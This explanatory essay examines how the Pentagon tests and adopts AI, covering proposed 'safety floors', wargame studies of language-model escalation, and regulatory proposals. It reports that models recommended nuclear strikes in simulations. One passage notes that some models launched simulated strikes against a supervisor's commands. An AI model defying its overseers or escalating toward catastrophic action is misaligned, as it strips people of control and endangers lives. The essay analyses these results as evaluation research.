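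The department's 2025 inventory lists 315 AI uses, nearly 31 percent more than the year before, and 188 of them are active, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* classifies 170 of the entries as support for law enforcement, where a misread license plate could lead officers to stop the wrong car. The department compiles the inventory itself, so some of the growth may reflect fuller reporting.

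### Does testing slow adoption?

The Pentagon's current leaders worry more about delay than about haste. The CDAO describes its approach as "shattering bureaucratic inertia" and taking "calculated risks". Hegseth justified the cuts to the test office partly by saying that its extra functions slowed deployment of the best systems. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the June memorandum puts speed of adoption ahead of the cautious governance that came before it.

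Critics of lengthy testing have a case, because in a war for survival, fielding a weapon too late can lead to as many deaths as fielding it too early. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it now takes as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk that new equipment would fail at the front, the soldier answered, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Steckler also cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 percent of the development cost of fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons.

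But testing is often not the main cause of delay. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. The services insisted on their existing contracts, and a committee of officers who may have lacked the technical expertise chose the aircraft. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which had performed poorly in Ukraine because their early tests hadn't prepared them for heavy jamming. More testing might have saved the Pentagon time and money.

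Schmidt and Guertin say too little testing can also slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. Steckler describes how the captain of an American warship postponed an AI-based software update in 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis, because of uncertainty about using it in combat. But Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, so better test results alone might not have changed the captain's mind.

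Elbaum agrees with much of the complaint about delays in adopting AI. He said in the talk that the AI uses that agencies listed felt like technology from 2016 or 2017. He praised the Defense Innovation Unit for pairing companies with military teams that have a specific problem, which shortens the path from invention to deployment. In his 2026 article, he explicitly calls for faster adoption. He differs from the Pentagon's leaders over which delays to remove. He would speed up purchasing and integration, and use automatic checks to help testing keep pace. He also expects stable AI behaviour to give commanders the confidence to use it more.

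Steckler also wants the Pentagon to modernize testing without gutting it, and to match the amount of testing to the system. A new fighter probably deserves years of evaluation, while troops can try out a cheap drone in the field and its makers can update it quickly.

Language models don't fit neatly at either end of that scale, because they are as easy to update as a cheap drone's software but thousands of people may depend on the same one. A soldier who distrusts a drone can pick up another, but a bad update to a shared model could reach every user at once. Ukraine's approach would suit language models only if the Pentagon could spot a fault quickly and restore the previous version.

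## What remedies does he propose, and what supports them?

Elbaum's main technical remedy is meant to catch faulty updates before they reach the troops. In his June 2026 article, he calls on the Pentagon to set up "automated safety floors", checks that would "guarantee" that updates never cause catastrophic regressions. He also wants a system's behaviour to stay stable when its input changes slightly.

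Elbaum describes the floor in only a few lines and doesn't explain how to implement it. He doesn't say who would choose the tests, which regressions count as catastrophic, or who could overrule a failed check. Judging by ordinary software practice, a floor would probably be a stored set of scenarios that a program runs on every new version. If a version failed a scenario on a critical list, the program would block it and the old version would stay in service.

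Such a check has to look beyond the average score. In an invented example, testers keep 1,000 scenarios. The old model passes 900 of them and the update passes 930, so the update looks better. But the testers can also sort the scenarios by how both versions did:

| | Update passes | Update fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passed | 860 | 40 |
| Old model failed | 70 | 30 |

An update might fix 70 old failures and introduce 40 new ones. If the old failures were clumsy summaries and the new ones are ambulances mislabeled as military trucks, nobody should install it. A minimum standard therefore has to compare the versions scenario by scenario, and somebody has to decide beforehand which failures matter most.

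Language models make the comparison harder because they can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model passes each of the 1,000 scenarios 95 percent of the time. If testers run it twice unchanged, about 48 scenarios (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) will pass the first time and fail the second. Forty apparent regressions could then be due to chance, so testers would have to run each scenario many times on both versions.

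Real models vary more than that on some questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models questions about nuclear policy, repeating each question five times with the answers in random order. The models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases when asked how far to escalate a crisis. The benchmark also has no answer key, since experts disagree about what a government should do. A floor could show that an update had changed a model's advice, but somebody would still have to judge whether the new advice was worse.

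Elbaum's requirement that a system remain stable under small changes of input partly avoids this problem. Testers can reword a question or add typing errors and see whether the answer changes, without knowing which answer is right.

However, no set of tests can provide the guarantee he asks for. The weapon that made 300 correct decisions could still have an error rate of about 1 percent. With the same 95 percent confidence, n trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and new evidence after each update.

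Stored scenarios also stop being a fair sample once developers adjust the model to pass them. A safety floor would still be valuable because it would be good at catching known faults that return, but it would be much worse at finding new ones.

### The wargame experiment

Elbaum and Panter tested a simpler remedy in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They asked whether people with no technical training could make a language model less warlike by changing one setting or adding a few instructions. Off-the-shelf models are those available to the public, or government versions built on them.

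They were responding to two studies. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five such models play a wargame in which one model controlled eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All the models escalated unpredictably, and sometimes suddenly. In 2025, an earlier benchmark by Jensen's group found large differences between seven models across 400 scenarios. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

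Elbaum and Panter reused Rivera's wargame with its neutral opening, in which no invasion or cyberattack has occurred. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. One small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight countries. Elbaum and Panter chose it as a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the models in Rivera's study.

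The setting they changed was temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. The model turns its scores for the candidate words into probabilities as the digit-reading network does, but first divides each score by the temperature T:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If one of two candidates scores one point higher than the other, the model picks it 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and almost always at 0.01.

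They also tried three additions to the instructions, each no longer than about 50 words. The first summarized a RAND review of research on escalation. The second told the model to write down, before acting, how it would balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions. The third told it to write down ways to de-escalate. They ran the game ten times for each treatment.

| Treatment | Mean escalation score per country | Change |
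|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Planning prompt | 4.61 | −28% |
| De-escalation prompt | 2.76 | −57% |

The countries still escalated as the game went on, but by less. On the last day, the average score was 11.1 with the original settings, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt.

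With the original settings, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six across all eight countries and ten games. With the de-escalation prompt, there were none. But ten games are very few for an event this rare. Even if a quarter of all games included a nuclear action, a set of ten would have none about 6 percent of the time (0.75^10).

Elbaum and Panter admit that they tested a single model in a game with a fixed length and a fixed list of actions, that their score may leave out some aspects of escalation, and that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. The last is a serious gap, because a country that abandoned an ally at the first threat could score very well. They acknowledge that some escalation is desirable and that the aim should be to match a model's advice to what its users need.

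They conclude from these results that calls to restrict language models in national security are "premature". The experiment is better evidence for testing each configuration, meaning the model together with its settings and instructions. If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve the score, testers learn little about the version a staff officer will use by testing the bare model. A test of the restrained version is no longer valid once somebody deletes those words or raises the temperature. The Pentagon would have to test each configuration and control who may alter it. Until it does, a restriction seems reasonable.

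### Newer models in wargames

Wargame studies from 2026 confirm that small configuration changes affect how models behave and can make them more aggressive. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional country that could destroy an unarmed rival without risk of retaliation. In a scenario where the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese.

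Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English, and the launch rate rose to 93 percent. An instruction to do the analysis in Japanese lowered the rate to 37 percent. Neither instruction mentioned war, and an official could easily add one like it for convenience.

Elbaum and Panter expected more sophisticated models to be easier to restrain than their small one. Touchent's results raise some doubt about this, because four of the nine models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3, launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every scenario and language. But Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, and didn't try a de-escalation prompt on them.

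In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three models played rival nuclear powers over 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. These rates are far higher than Elbaum and Panter's, but Payne's games began in a crisis and had a winner, so the models may not explain the difference.

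Payne's most useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't completely separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Whatever the cause, testers who had tried only the open-ended games would have missed the escalation and thought the model cautious.

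The 2026 benchmark also suggests that a low temperature won't work equally well for every model. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is mild. Jensen and colleagues found that 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came on questions where it chose a non-nuclear option in other runs, so less randomness might remove many of them. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers. Jensen and colleagues conclude that anyone who deploys a model with custom instructions, documents and tools should have the whole system tested independently.

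Prompts also work only if the model obeys them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The paper concludes that no one can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. If that is right, tests can still show that one configuration is safer than another, but they can't certify either as safe.

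### An AI Commission

Someone must also have the power to act on bad test results. In *Artificial Intelligence Priorities for the Next Administration* (2024), Elbaum and Segal urged the incoming Trump administration to create an AI Commission. They argued that the market rewards companies for releasing a product before they can assure its safety, and that no existing agency had the expertise, resources and authority to regulate AI.

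Elbaum and Segal modeled their proposed commission on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The commission would write rules, inspect AI systems, check that they were good enough for their intended uses, and penalize companies whose systems failed. It would also collect reports of incidents, investigate them and order recalls where necessary. They expected these powers to push companies to improve their quality control.

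The American road-safety regulator is a slightly surprising model for the commission, given how much Elbaum emphasizes assurance before deployment. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator does much of its work after the cars are on sale. Elbaum and Segal don't say whether their commission would have to approve an AI system before its release.

Recalls would work better for some AI systems than for cars, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it for everyone at once. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, after people have made copies. The Mistral model in the wargame experiment is open-weight.

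Elbaum and Segal also wanted more public money for AI research at universities, partly so that people outside the AI companies could evaluate the technology. The National Science Foundation spent over $800 million on AI research in 2023, while OpenAI's costs for training and running its models could reach $7 billion in 2024.

Existing federal rules cover parts of what the commission would do. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. The required practices include testing systems before deployment and monitoring them for harm afterwards. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the systems.

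The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the requirements. Some, including NASA and the Labor Department, had. Others had reclassified some of their uses or were still finishing the work, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline altogether. Reclassifying a use lets an agency decide whether the rules apply, though it may be proper. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*.

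The government relies on a voluntary accord with the companies that build the models. President Trump and six of the companies signed it in September 2026. Each company has until December 31 to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, but faces no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for the companies' controls and reviews by their boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

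A bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would come closer to the commission. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill, says the bill would require independent checks of the most powerful models. The government would set the standard for acceptable risk.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
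| AI Commission (proposed 2024) | A federal regulator | Penalties, investigation, recall |
| Rules for high-impact AI | The agency that uses the system | The agency must stop using a system that lacks the required safeguards |
| White House accord | The company and an auditor it hires | No penalty for missing the deadline |
| Obernolte-Trahan bill | Independent verifiers | An attorney general can go to court |

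Elbaum and Segal's proposed commission would mainly add outside inspection combined with the power to punish a company or recall its product. No arrangement now in force has both. They don't say whether the commission could inspect weapons or classified systems, so it might do little for the Pentagon.

Elbaum returned to regulation in February 2026 with "The AI Trilemma", a *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with Sebastian Mallaby. Mallaby describes the trilemma as a partial conflict between American policymakers' goals of staying ahead of China, reassuring an anxious public and keeping innovation alive.

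Mallaby has since argued for a stricter regulator than the one in the 2024 memo. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, he called for a federal authority that must examine the most advanced models before release, much as drug regulators examine medicines. It would block a model that gave advice on building a bioweapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Mallaby was speaking for himself, so the interview doesn't show that Elbaum has changed his proposal. The two proposals would also catch different faults. A model could refuse every question about bioweapons and still be very bad at telling an ambulance from a truck. An inspector who checked the model for its intended use might notice that.

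### Early access and faster adoption

Elbaum's other proposals are mainly about speed. He worries that Chinese firms copy American models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. He argues that because the Pentagon builds on commercial models, its advantage can disappear before it finishes integrating them.

He therefore wants the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, to station liaisons inside the leading companies. When a liaison saw a major advance coming, the Pentagon would negotiate exclusive use of the model before its public release and pay the company an "overmatch premium" for the lost revenue. The CDAO would buy the model and build it into important work months before the public launch. Because the Pentagon would keep refining the model and connect it to others in workflows, some of a safety floor's scenarios would have to test an entire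 workflow.

Early access to a model three months before its public release would give testers three more months, if the Pentagon waited until the release to field it. The liaisons could also help, because testers who knew what a model would be able to do could start writing scenarios before it arrived.

But Elbaum wants the period mainly as a head start, which he describes as time to integrate the model into critical systems before adversaries can begin to copy it. Every week of testing would use up some of that time. The CDAO would also be under pressure to show results for the premium, and the Pentagon's cuts to its testing staff may leave fewer people to use any extra time.

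Another drawback of exclusive access is that the public and most outside researchers couldn't look for holes in a model during the exclusive period. Elbaum expects users to find holes in general-purpose models that testers miss, and soldiers might be the first to find them.

A recent executive order already lets the government see certain models up to 30 days before release, under what the Hoover Institution (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators. Thirty days might be enough to test a model against an existing safety floor, but probably not to design one for a new kind of model.

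The Pentagon could protect the time for testing by agreeing in advance that no model enters service until it passes its tests, even if the public release comes first. It would then sometimes lose the head start it had paid for, and Elbaum doesn't say whether he would give up the head start or the testing time.
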